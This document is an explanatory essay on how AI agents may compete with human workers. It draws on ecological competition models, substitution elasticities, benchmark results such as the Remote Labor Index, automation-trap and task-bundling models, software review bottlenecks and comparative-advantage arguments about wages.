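| R* rule | The seller with the lowest break-even price takes the market |
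| Stable coexistence | Demand for each kind of worker recovers when that kind becomes rare |
| Mutualism | Complements, where cheaper agents raise demand for human work |
| Refuge | Work that agents can't do, or that laws or customers reserve for people |

The cost per unit has to include failures. An agent that charges €1 a page but gets half the pages wrong costs at least €2 per usable page, plus the pay of whoever finds the mistakes.

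The R* rule applies well to work, with the break-even price in place of R*. The translator who corrects four pages an hour and won't work for less than €15 an hour breaks even at €3.75 a page, and the agent breaks even at €1. While the price is above €1, someone can profit by running another copy of the agent, and each copy pushes the price down. Once the price drops below €3.75, translators start to leave, just as a species declines when its food falls below its R*. As in ecology, both can survive if there are two kinds of work and each has the lower break-even price for one of them.

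Overlap is harder to translate, because the elasticity of substitution uses a different scale. An infinite elasticity corresponds to complete overlap, but an elasticity of zero means that people and machines are each useless without the other, unlike two species with no overlap, which have nothing to do with each other. In the textbook formula for labor demand, the equivalent of no overlap is when the elasticity of substitution (σ) equals the response of sales to the product's price (η), so that cheaper machines leave demand for workers unchanged. When σ is below η, cheaper machines raise demand for workers, which is the equivalent of mutualism.

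### A worked example

Economists often describe how a firm combines two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on human work H and AI work A, output Y is

Y = [½H^((σ−1)/σ) + ½A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(HA).) A firm that wants to produce as cheaply as possible adjusts the two inputs until the last euro spent on each adds the same output. This gives a simple rule:

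spending on people / spending on AI = (price of human work / price of AI work)^(1−σ)

If a unit of human work costs ten times as much as a unit of AI work and σ is 2, the ratio is 10⁻¹. The firm spends €1 on people for every €10 on AI, so people get 1/11 of the money, or about 9%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Human share if people cost 10 times as much | Human share if people cost 100 times as much |
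|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Neither being easy to replace nor costing more than AI reduces the human share by itself. If people and AI cost the same, the human share is 50% at any elasticity, and at an elasticity of 0.5, costing more raises the human share. People lose most when they are both easy to replace and much more expensive than AI, which matches Chesson's condition for coexistence.

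People can earn more from a smaller share of spending if customers buy much more of the product. When σ is 2 and AI becomes ten times cheaper, the human share falls from 9% to 1%, so total spending on the product would have to rise about ninefold for people to earn as much as before.

The formula also favors people more than the ecological equations would. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the weaker species dies out once the stronger one's advantage passes a threshold. Here the human share never reaches zero at any finite elasticity, because the value of an additional person rises without limit as a firm employs fewer people. An economist who uses this formula therefore assumes the recovery from rarity that ecologists have to demonstrate. The niche may still be far too small to provide a living. At an elasticity of 10, the firm buys ten billion units of AI work for each unit of human work.

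### How much people and AI overlap now

Exposure scores are the broadest measure of overlap. Researchers estimate which tasks in each occupation AI could do or speed up. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of US workers hold jobs with tasks that language models could automate. The number is high partly because it counts jobs in which AI could do only some of the tasks. Exposure scores also don't show whether AI would substitute for workers, since a worker whose tasks go faster may become more valuable.

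The overlap between AI and human work seems to be growing across many tasks at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, based on the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. They found that AI mostly improved broadly and continuously, with little evidence that it suddenly mastered narrow groups of tasks. Gradual progress gives workers some warning, but because it is also broad, they have fewer nearby tasks to move to. The study covered only tasks that a language model can attempt, so it leaves out physical work.

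Work-sample tests measure overlap more directly by giving AI real professional work. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

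When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, the best result reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four months later, its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic figures cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

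In the July results, AI did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, which doesn't suggest that people will keep the longer projects. It still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

The acceptance rate also depends on who grades the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own 3D model. A judge can catch that only by opening the model in the right software, which AI judges are still bad at.

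The index also allows a rough cost comparison. The professionals' projects were worth about $580 on average, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If a client spends the full $150 every time and keeps only the acceptable results, each of those costs about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, which is more than the professional, and about $360 at 41.3%. This ignores the cost of checking, and the projects that AI completes may be worth less than average. On these assumptions, the agent became the cheaper option within four months even if the cost of an attempt stayed the same. The higher success rate increased both the agent's overlap with professionals and its competitive advantage, so the two are as hard to separate here as they are in ecology.

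Attempts are also getting cheaper. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reported a 20% price cut from the previous version. But Anthropic charges by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the cost of a finished job also depends on how much text it takes.

AI scores higher on some other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed an earlier version of this test, along with the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. They expected AI with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

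Tests on less tidy work support that caution. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

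Overlap can also vary a lot within one job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers probably give agents tasks they expect them to manage, so the rates for all research work may be lower.

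### Simulated competition for jobs

If agents are much better at some kinds of work than at others, a more varied economy should have more room for weaker competitors. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* tested a similar idea in AI-Work, a simulated freelance market where AI agents bid for jobs, build reputations, and can skip a round of bidding to train. Unlike a human freelancer, an agent can take several jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations get far more than an equal share.

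In one set of simulations, 100 agents acted at random. With only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same and close to 1 when one gets everything, was 0.70. With 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each, it fell to 0.24. Since the agents had no strategy, the niches came from the variety of jobs alone.

Another set used language-model agents that could plan. When the market published the winning bids, these agents undercut one another, prices kept falling, and the agents spent less time training. The falling prices resemble competition under the R* rule.

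Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, found that competing learning programs came to specialize in different conditions, such as rising and falling markets, without being told to. Only the best performer in each round learned from the result, which rewarded programs for not competing in the same conditions. They could not specialize this way when there was only one kind of condition.

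Neither simulation included people, and Li's programs all started out identical. The simulations show that variety lets similar competitors specialize. But if agents are cheaper and better than a person at everything, there may be no kind of work where the person can outcompete them.

### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a species, which can't choose to need less food, a worker can accept lower pay. If the translator settles for €10 an hour instead of €15, the break-even price falls from €3.75 to €2.50 a page. People can therefore keep jobs they would lose under the R* rule, but competition lowers their pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that falling wages give firms less reason to automate, but if wages fall almost to the cost of AI, workers "earn little more than the machines that would replace them." The analogy holds again at the subsistence wage, because workers can't live on less.

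People also own AI systems and buy what they produce, while competing species don't own each other. Humans as a group can therefore get richer while losing work to AI systems, although the workers who lose out may not share in the gains. The gains stay with people only as long as AI systems don't keep their own earnings.

Gause put the same amount of food in his tubes every day, but demand in an economy grows as people get richer and products get cheaper. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some of OpenAI's researchers run up coding-agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day. Over a working year that would be more than $5 million, much more than a company would normally save by replacing one researcher, so OpenAI is presumably paying for research that it wouldn't otherwise have done. But new demand helps workers only if some of it is for human work, and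 most of the European Commission's additional translation was raw machine output.

Workers, unlike the finches on Daphne, can retrain. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research showing that freelancers applied for a wider range of jobs after generative AI disrupted their markets. But retraining takes months or years, and the new occupation has to last long enough to justify the effort. AI systems improve in the meantime, and a new model can replace every copy of the old one almost at once. If progress is as broad as Mertens and colleagues found, agents may be able to do the new work before the worker has finished retraining.

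Finally, a population of *Paramecium* grows by reproducing, but the number of AI agents depends on investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Investors can build data centers years before demand can fill them, or stop building while the existing ones still make money. Biological growth rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast agents will spread.

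Agents also recover from rarity much faster than human workers do. Companies can bring agents back into an occupation as soon as doing so is profitable, while a profession that has stopped training newcomers takes years to rebuild.

### Firms that cut their own customers' income

Most customers live on wages, so paid demand depends on how many people have work, whereas the food in Gause's tubes didn't depend on how many *P. caudatum* survived. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modeled what happens when firms automate in an economy where demand depends on employment.

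In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each chooses how much of its work to automate. Their illustrative values are easiest to follow with a wage of $100 per task:

- AI does a task for $30, so automating it saves $70.
- Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, for example through new jobs, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry 0.5 × $70 = $35 in sales.
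- With seven firms, the firm that automates the task bears only a seventh of this loss, or $5. Its competitors bear the other $30.
- Some tasks are harder to automate than others. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

Automating a task saves a firm $70 but loses it $5 in sales, so each firm keeps automating until converting the next task would cost $65, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in sales they lose between them and stop at 35%. Deciding separately leaves both firms and workers worse off than deciding together. Each firm's profit rises by less than 2% of its original wage bill instead of about 6%, and workers' total income falls by roughly 45% instead of 25%.

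A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its competitors' layoffs, and it would give up its own savings. Hardin described the same kind of trap in 1968 for herders who overgraze a shared pasture. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss, whereas a monopolist would stop at 35%. A $30 tax on each automated task would fix the problem by charging a firm for the sales its competitors lose. A universal basic income would help people who lost work, but it wouldn't change any firm's decision about whether to automate the next task.

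The result depends on money leaving the industry and not coming back. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, what firms do is closer to what would be best for them. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending across all of them. But owners and customers who save money through automation can also spend or invest it across industries, and a model of one industry can't show which effect is larger. The model also measures income in dollars, so it leaves out what customers gain when prices fall.

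A distinctive sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that displacement wasn't yet large enough for this to show.

### Earlier uses of ecology in economics

Social scientists have borrowed from ecology before, with mixed success. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations find it hard to change, so industries change mostly because old organizations fail and new ones replace them. Later researchers counted the births and deaths of newspapers, breweries and labor unions. They often found, as the theory predicts, that new organizations appear faster as their type becomes familiar and then more slowly as competition grows. The theory was better at describing whole populations than at predicting which organization would survive.

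A related theory explained why small breweries spread in the United States after a few large brewers had taken over the mass market. The large brewers made beer for the average drinker and left drinkers with unusual tastes to small breweries. People might find similar niches alongside AI agents. But the large brewers ignored small markets because variety was expensive for them, and agents can often customize their work at little extra cost.

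Models of competing technologies use growth curves closely related to the Lotka-Volterra equations. These curves often fit past data well, but their forecasts can be badly wrong. In the late 1970s, Cesare Marchetti and Nebojša Nakićenović fitted such curves to more than a century of world energy use and projected that coal would nearly disappear early in the 21st century. Coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy, partly because of enormous new demand in China.

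*Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (Ribeiro, 2025) applies the competition equations to incomes in Brazil, treating the richest 1% and everyone else as two species. The two mostly coexisted stably from 1982 to 2008. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every population has a richest 1%. The paper also reviews tests of an older model that treats employment and workers' share of income like predator and prey. The data moved in roughly the cycles the model predicts, but didn't match its predicted values.

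### Four predictions

The equations borrowed from ecology have predicted the direction of changes better than their size or timing. Applied to AI and work, they make four predictions about direction. To test these fairly, researchers would need to measure overlap and costs before looking at what happened to jobs and pay.

1. Workers should lose the most where overlap and the cost gap are both large. If jobs with high overlap did equally badly whether AI was much cheaper or barely cheaper, this prediction would be wrong.

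2. People should move toward work that AI does less well. At OpenAI, for example, researchers should spend less of their time monitoring training runs and more of it on the code that runs finished models. Since success on the Remote Labor Index didn't depend on a project's length, freelancers shouldn't expect to be safe just by taking longer projects.

3. Where AI can substitute for people, differences between them should protect workers less as AI gets cheaper, even if it gets no better. The best test would be a large price cut for a model whose abilities stay the same. Work that the law reserves for people should be an exception for as long as the law lasts.

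4. Pay should rise for human work that AI needs but can't do, if that work becomes scarce. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets. They also involve more hours, so this doesn't show that hourly pay has risen. The second prediction can also work against this one, because displaced workers who move into the remaining human jobs make that work less scarce and hold its pay down. Pay should therefore rise most where newcomers need years of training or a license.

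## Tasks, jobs and bottlenecks

In the ecological comparison, a person and an AI agent compete for a whole job. Economists who study automation usually start with tasks, because machines tend to take over one part of a job at a time.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The standard model comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They arrange all the tasks in the economy in a line, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Machines do the tasks up to some point on the line and people do the rest. When machines improve, that point moves and people lose tasks (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper, so the economy produces more and demand rises for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

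The simplest version assumes that every task receives the same share of spending, whatever it costs. Workers' total pay then equals their share of the tasks times the economy's output. Suppose people do 80% of tasks and AI takes over 1% of all tasks. Workers' share falls from 80% to 79%, which by itself cuts their pay by 1.25%. If AI does those tasks at half the cost, output rises by about 0.7%, so total pay still falls by about 0.6%. In general, a small step of automation lowers total pay if

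ln(cost with people / cost with AI) < 1 / people's share of tasks

where ln is the natural logarithm. When people do 80% of tasks, workers as a group lose unless the newly automated tasks cost at least 3.5 times as much with people as with AI. When people do half of all tasks, the figure is 7.4 times, and at a quarter it is 55 times. The less work people have left, the more each further step of automation has to save before they gain from it.

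Workers therefore have most to fear from machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give self-checkout as an example. A store that installs it needs fewer cashiers, but its prices barely fall, so it doesn't sell much more. (Their estimates for industrial robots in the United States also show displacement outweighing the gains.)

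When the economy adds tasks that people do better than machines, workers' share goes back up, which is called the reinstatement effect. In the example, new human tasks amounting to 1% of the total would restore the share to 80%. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that US statistical agencies didn't recognize web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. They also note that the people who gain from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise lost its value.

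The model assumes that new tasks are the ones that suit people best. That was reasonable for most of the history of automation, because a machine built for old tasks couldn't do new ones. With agents that can learn a new task as soon as someone describes it, it is no longer safe to assume that new tasks will create work for people, an effect called reinstatement.

### When cheaper AI displaces fewer people

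A simulation in Fofanah (2026), *Displacement Is Endogenous*, illustrates a surprising consequence of the productivity effect. In it, AI systems and 300 people apply for jobs at 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough and add positions when they expect the extra output to pay for them. In the main version, a 1% fall in a product's price raises sales by 2%.

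Fofanah ran each setting 30 times with AI and 30 times without. AI raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points at 70% of the human wage, and by more than twice as much at the full human wage.

| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment, in points | Fall in number of people employed | People dismissed per run | Positions at all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12 | 22 | 312 |
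| 80% | 7.0 | 21 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 28 | 0 | 277 |

Without AI, the firms had about 250 positions. They expanded most when AI was cheap, and people got some of the new positions. A firm dismissed someone only if switching to AI would save more than the cost of firing within 12 periods, so dismissals stopped once AI cost at least 90% of the wage. Even then, AI applicants took openings that people would otherwise have filled. People had to search for openings, while AI applicants saw every posting immediately and applied to five firms per period. Limiting AI to one application per period barely helped. Unemployment still rose by 8.5 points when AI cost as much as a human worker.

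Unemployment depended even more on how strongly demand responded to price cuts than on the price of AI. When AI cost 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points if a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.5%, but by only 0.3 points if it raised sales by 8%. The labor-demand formula for translators also shows that this response matters.

The simulation leaves out some important differences between people and AI. Wages are fixed, so people can't compete by accepting less, and displacement can't show up as lower pay. Each applicant's ability is a single number, so people can't be better than AI at some tasks and worse at others. The supply of AI applicants never runs out. Fofanah chose the parameters to show a mechanism, not to match a real market, and didn't test AI that costs less than 70% of the wage. Agents already cost far less than that for some work, and the trend in the table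 may not continue at those prices.

The result at equal cost probably applies best to employers who struggle to fill vacancies, since others would have little reason to pay a human wage for AI. Fofanah's results also suggest that protection against dismissal would only partly help. When firing was too expensive to be worthwhile, AI at 70% of the wage still reduced employment by five people, compared with 12 when firing cost less.

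### Why losing a task need not mean losing the job

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms assign each task to the person or machine that does it most cheaply. In practice, employers mostly hire people for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and splitting a bundle can be expensive. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone and leave the other to a person.

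A job is a weak bundle of tasks if splitting it costs little. AI then takes over one task, the human job narrows, and demand for workers falls unless customers buy enough extra output. When splitting is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI makes workers better at the job without replacing them. Two occupations equally exposed to AI can therefore have very different prospects.

Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, in its summary of a talk by Garicano, lists several reasons why tasks stay together. The tasks may have to be done in step with each other, or an employer may be able to judge only the combined result. Doing one task can also teach a person something they need for another. For example, people may be faster at debugging code they wrote themselves, according to Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026).

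Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code and debugging then takes seven hours, the programmer saves one hour instead of four. If AI does the debugging, the programmer saves all four, because the code has already been written by then. This could help explain why AI that can do half of someone's tasks often saves much less than half of their time.

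Translators who correct machine drafts can have the same problem, but clients often split the job anyway. Translators paid by the page aren't paid for the extra hours, so workers aren't always protected when splitting their job is inefficient.

*Messy Jobs* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that AI will struggle most with the parts of jobs that involve judgment, coordination, accountability, relationships and knowledge that is hard to put into words. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives two examples from a talk by Garicano, nurses and store managers. AI may be able to do much of the thinking in these jobs, but the thinking is mixed with physical and social work. A junior lawyer drafting a routine contract clause is less protected, because someone else can easily check the result. Radiology is the best-known job to have survived the automation of one of its main tasks.

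The bundle of tasks that makes up a job can also change. Chin and colleagues describe research in which AI makes it easier to coordinate tasks and pass information between them, which can split a job even if AI doesn't fully automate any part of it. According to Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), automation tends to split a job when the machine connects to other work in a standard way, but can widen it when running the machine takes knowledge that only the worker has.

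Gans also finds that a strong bundle can save a senior job while eliminating a junior one. If a law partner can draft contracts with AI while advising the client, the partner's job gets broader and the firm may no longer need the associate who used to write the drafts. In that case, the bundle protects people who already have the broadest jobs.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Workers who keep their jobs may earn more or less than before. Autor and Thompson argue that this depends on whether automation removes their easy tasks or their expert ones, which require specialized training or experience. They compare two US occupations that 40 years ago seemed likely to lose out to computers.

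Accounting clerks lost mostly easy tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work, such as resolving discrepancies between accounts, was harder, so fewer people qualified for the job. Their wages rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training. Many more people could do the remaining work of counting and stocking. Wages fell by 13% and employment grew by 175%.

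Multiplying the two changes gives the change in each occupation's total pay. Total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5%, even though those who remained were much better paid. Inventory clerks each earned less, but their total pay more than doubled. Whether automation was good for an occupation therefore depends on whether we measure total pay, the number of jobs or pay per job.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They estimated how much expertise each task required by measuring how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18%. Its employment tended to fall, because fewer people could meet the higher requirements.

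This partly contradicts the usual account, in which automation reduces demand for workers and so lowers both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson accept that losing tasks also has that effect, so the outcome depends on both effects. Demand for the product matters too. Online retail needed far more warehouse workers during those decades, which probably explains some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks.

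The same task can be one of the easier parts of one job and one of the more skilled parts of another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but one of an editorial assistant's main skills, so an AI proofreader could help the professor and lower the assistant's pay. The expertise an occupation requires can also fall and later rise. Amazon's software removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and its robots may now take over the physical work and leave fewer, more technical jobs.

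AI can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who share an occupation but have different skills. In occupations exposed to AI, workers who are best at processing information lose pay, while those who are best at dealing with customers or coordinating others gain. These losses and gains could leave the occupation's average pay unchanged.

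### The weakest step

Some products are worthless if a single step goes wrong. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so good work at one step is worth more when the other steps are also done well.

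Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done by a different worker who gets it right 90% of the time, so 35% of the products work. If AI takes over nine of the steps and does them perfectly, 90% of the products work, and every failure comes from the person who does the tenth. Raising that person's reliability from 90% to 99% now adds nine percentage points to the success rate, compared with 3.5 before AI. The employer has more reason to find a careful person and pay them well, so AI complements that person while displacing the other nine.

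Speeding up one task has similar limits. If someone has to check a team's code, writing the code a hundred times faster doesn't finish the project a hundred times faster. Economists call the step that holds back the rest a weak link or bottleneck.

### Bottlenecks in software

Software is a good test of this idea because programmers record each stage of their work. They save changes in small batches called commits, then combine the commits into a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. They publish finished versions for users as releases.

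Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. All the tools together, including agents that work unsupervised, raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The gains shrank in much the same way for two separate types of tool:

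| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more work, such as checking and coordination. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which makes them strong complements. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and nothing else changes, the output of the next grows by a factor of

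[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the 51% observed. However much code autocomplete adds, the predicted increase in files can't exceed 59%. Applied at all five later stages, the formula predicts that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Supervised agents did better than that, presumably because they also help with later stages. But the model is very simple, and Demirer and colleagues fitted it only to the autocomplete figures. Some of the shrinkage may also come from what they counted, since AI tends to write longer code, which inflates line counts, and a release may contain more new features than it used to.

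The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before 2025's new agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the additional apps weren't very good, or people had no time to discover them.

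*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that got larger gains in the middle of the process. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set developers the goal of doubling their pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 to 44 a month. Developers' own use of AI accounts for a rise to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest was a company-wide rise in output, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that was also due to AI.

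The additional code created more work for reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, even when they were no larger. The bottleneck argument predicts this result when writing code gets faster and reviewing it doesn't.

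The two studies are compatible because they measure different things, pull requests and releases. The company was also unusually favorable for AI because it had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. The gains in its older code were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Automating the bottleneck

The company solved much of its reviewing problem by automating reviews too. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If a company can automate a bottleneck within a year, the people who do that work gain only a brief advantage.

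Demirer and colleagues see the same shift across generations of tools. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but newer agents also prepare commits and pull requests. As agents improve, the gap between code written and software released may narrow. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that because adopting AI is expensive, firms will invest more readily if they can automate a whole job. A job with few tasks left to automate is therefore a more attractive target, even if those tasks are the most valuable.

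The pay of the last person in the process could fall suddenly. In the ten-step example, suppose a working product is worth €1,000. A person who gets the last step right 99% of the time produces €990 on average, and an AI that gets it right 90% of the time produces €900. The employer would pay the person at most €90 more per product than the AI costs. Once the AI reaches 98%, that premium falls to €10, although the step is as important as ever. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* similarly argues that as full automation becomes credible, the worker may be contributing more while the employer's alternative improves.

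Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that automating one bottleneck usually exposes another. When AI reviews the code, someone still has to decide what to build, test whether customers want it, and take responsibility when it fails. The company may also have problems that haven't shown up yet. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but He and colleagues note that this measure doesn't count outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. If those problems accumulate, the company may need human reviewers again.

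This reply is convincing for the next few bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that there will always be another one for people to fill. To keep people employed, a bottleneck also has to be work that someone will pay a person to do. If new apps are limited by how much time users have to try them, that scarcity doesn't raise programmers' pay. Restrepo has since asked what would happen to wages if AI could do all bottleneck work, which he defines as work the economy can't keep growing without.

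## Comparative advantage and the example of the horse

Even if AI could do every kind of bottleneck work, it couldn't do all of it at once. Many economists therefore expect people to keep some work through comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than others, meaning that they give up less of other work to do it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because she can't bill clients for the hours she spends typing.

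Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post that the economist Noah Smith published in 2024 and reissued with clarifications in 2026, applies this to AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes better than people at every task.
2. At any given time there is only so much compute, and people don't need compute to work.
3. Compute that goes to one task isn't available for another, so the real cost of using it is the value of its best alternative use.
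4. The owners of AI therefore use it where its lead over people is most valuable, and people do the rest.

Smith imagines a unit of compute that produces $1,000 of value if AI uses it for an hour-long medical appointment, or $2,000 if AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. AI is five times as productive as the doctor at the appointment, but using the compute there would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. So AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

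Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly relies on people being limited by time and AI by compute.

### What the work would pay

Suppose one copy of an AI costs $1 an hour, and in that hour it does as much as a person could do in ten hours of the work they are best at. No employer would pay the person more than 10 cents an hour, because AI does the same work for that price. Now suppose companies that want to design drugs and chips bid for the same compute until an hour of it costs $100. An employer could then pay the person up to $10 an hour. In general,

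highest possible wage = price of an AI hour / hours of human work that AI does in that hour

Restrepo's wage formula for an economy in which AI can do everything rests on the same comparison.

Comparative advantage determines which task a person should do. Suppose an hour of compute costs $100, and in that hour AI can do ten hours of a person's tutoring or 1,000 hours of their bookkeeping. The person could earn up to $10 an hour as a tutor but only 10 cents as a bookkeeper, so they should tutor. Everyone has some task at which they are least far behind AI, so there is always some wage at which hiring them makes sense, as long as supervising them costs nothing.

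That wage may be too low to live on. If the subsistence wage is $5 an hour, the tutor can earn it only if compute costs at least $50 an hour. If a later model can do 100 hours of tutoring in one hour of compute, that minimum rises to $500 an hour.

The principle of comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximize total output, but not what anyone will earn. It already applies to everyone alive, yet about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that, with AI, people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and earn a fraction of what they earn now.

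### Whether compute would stay expensive

Many technologists tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replies that abundant AI would make society richer, which would increase demand for AI's most valuable uses and so raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else.

This is true of the most valuable uses, but the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that still gets any. Suppose there are uses worth $2,000 an hour for a million hours of compute a day, uses worth $100 an hour for another million, and uses worth $1 an hour for a third million. If 1.5 million hours are available, compute costs $100 an hour. If 2.5 million are available, it costs $1, even though the best uses are still worth $2,000. Companies will keep building data centers as long as the price is higher than the cost of building and running them, so growing demand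 can keep compute expensive only while construction lags behind.

Smith thinks the supply of compute could lag demand for a long time, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But newer factories also make much more powerful chips, so the cost of a factory doesn't show what an hour of compute will cost.

Smith makes a bigger concession about energy. People don't need compute, but they and AI both need energy. If energy were the only thing limiting AI, AI's owners might bid up energy prices until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. In the 2026 version, Smith says his post can be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centers use. His optimism therefore depends partly on either technical bottlenecks or legislation.

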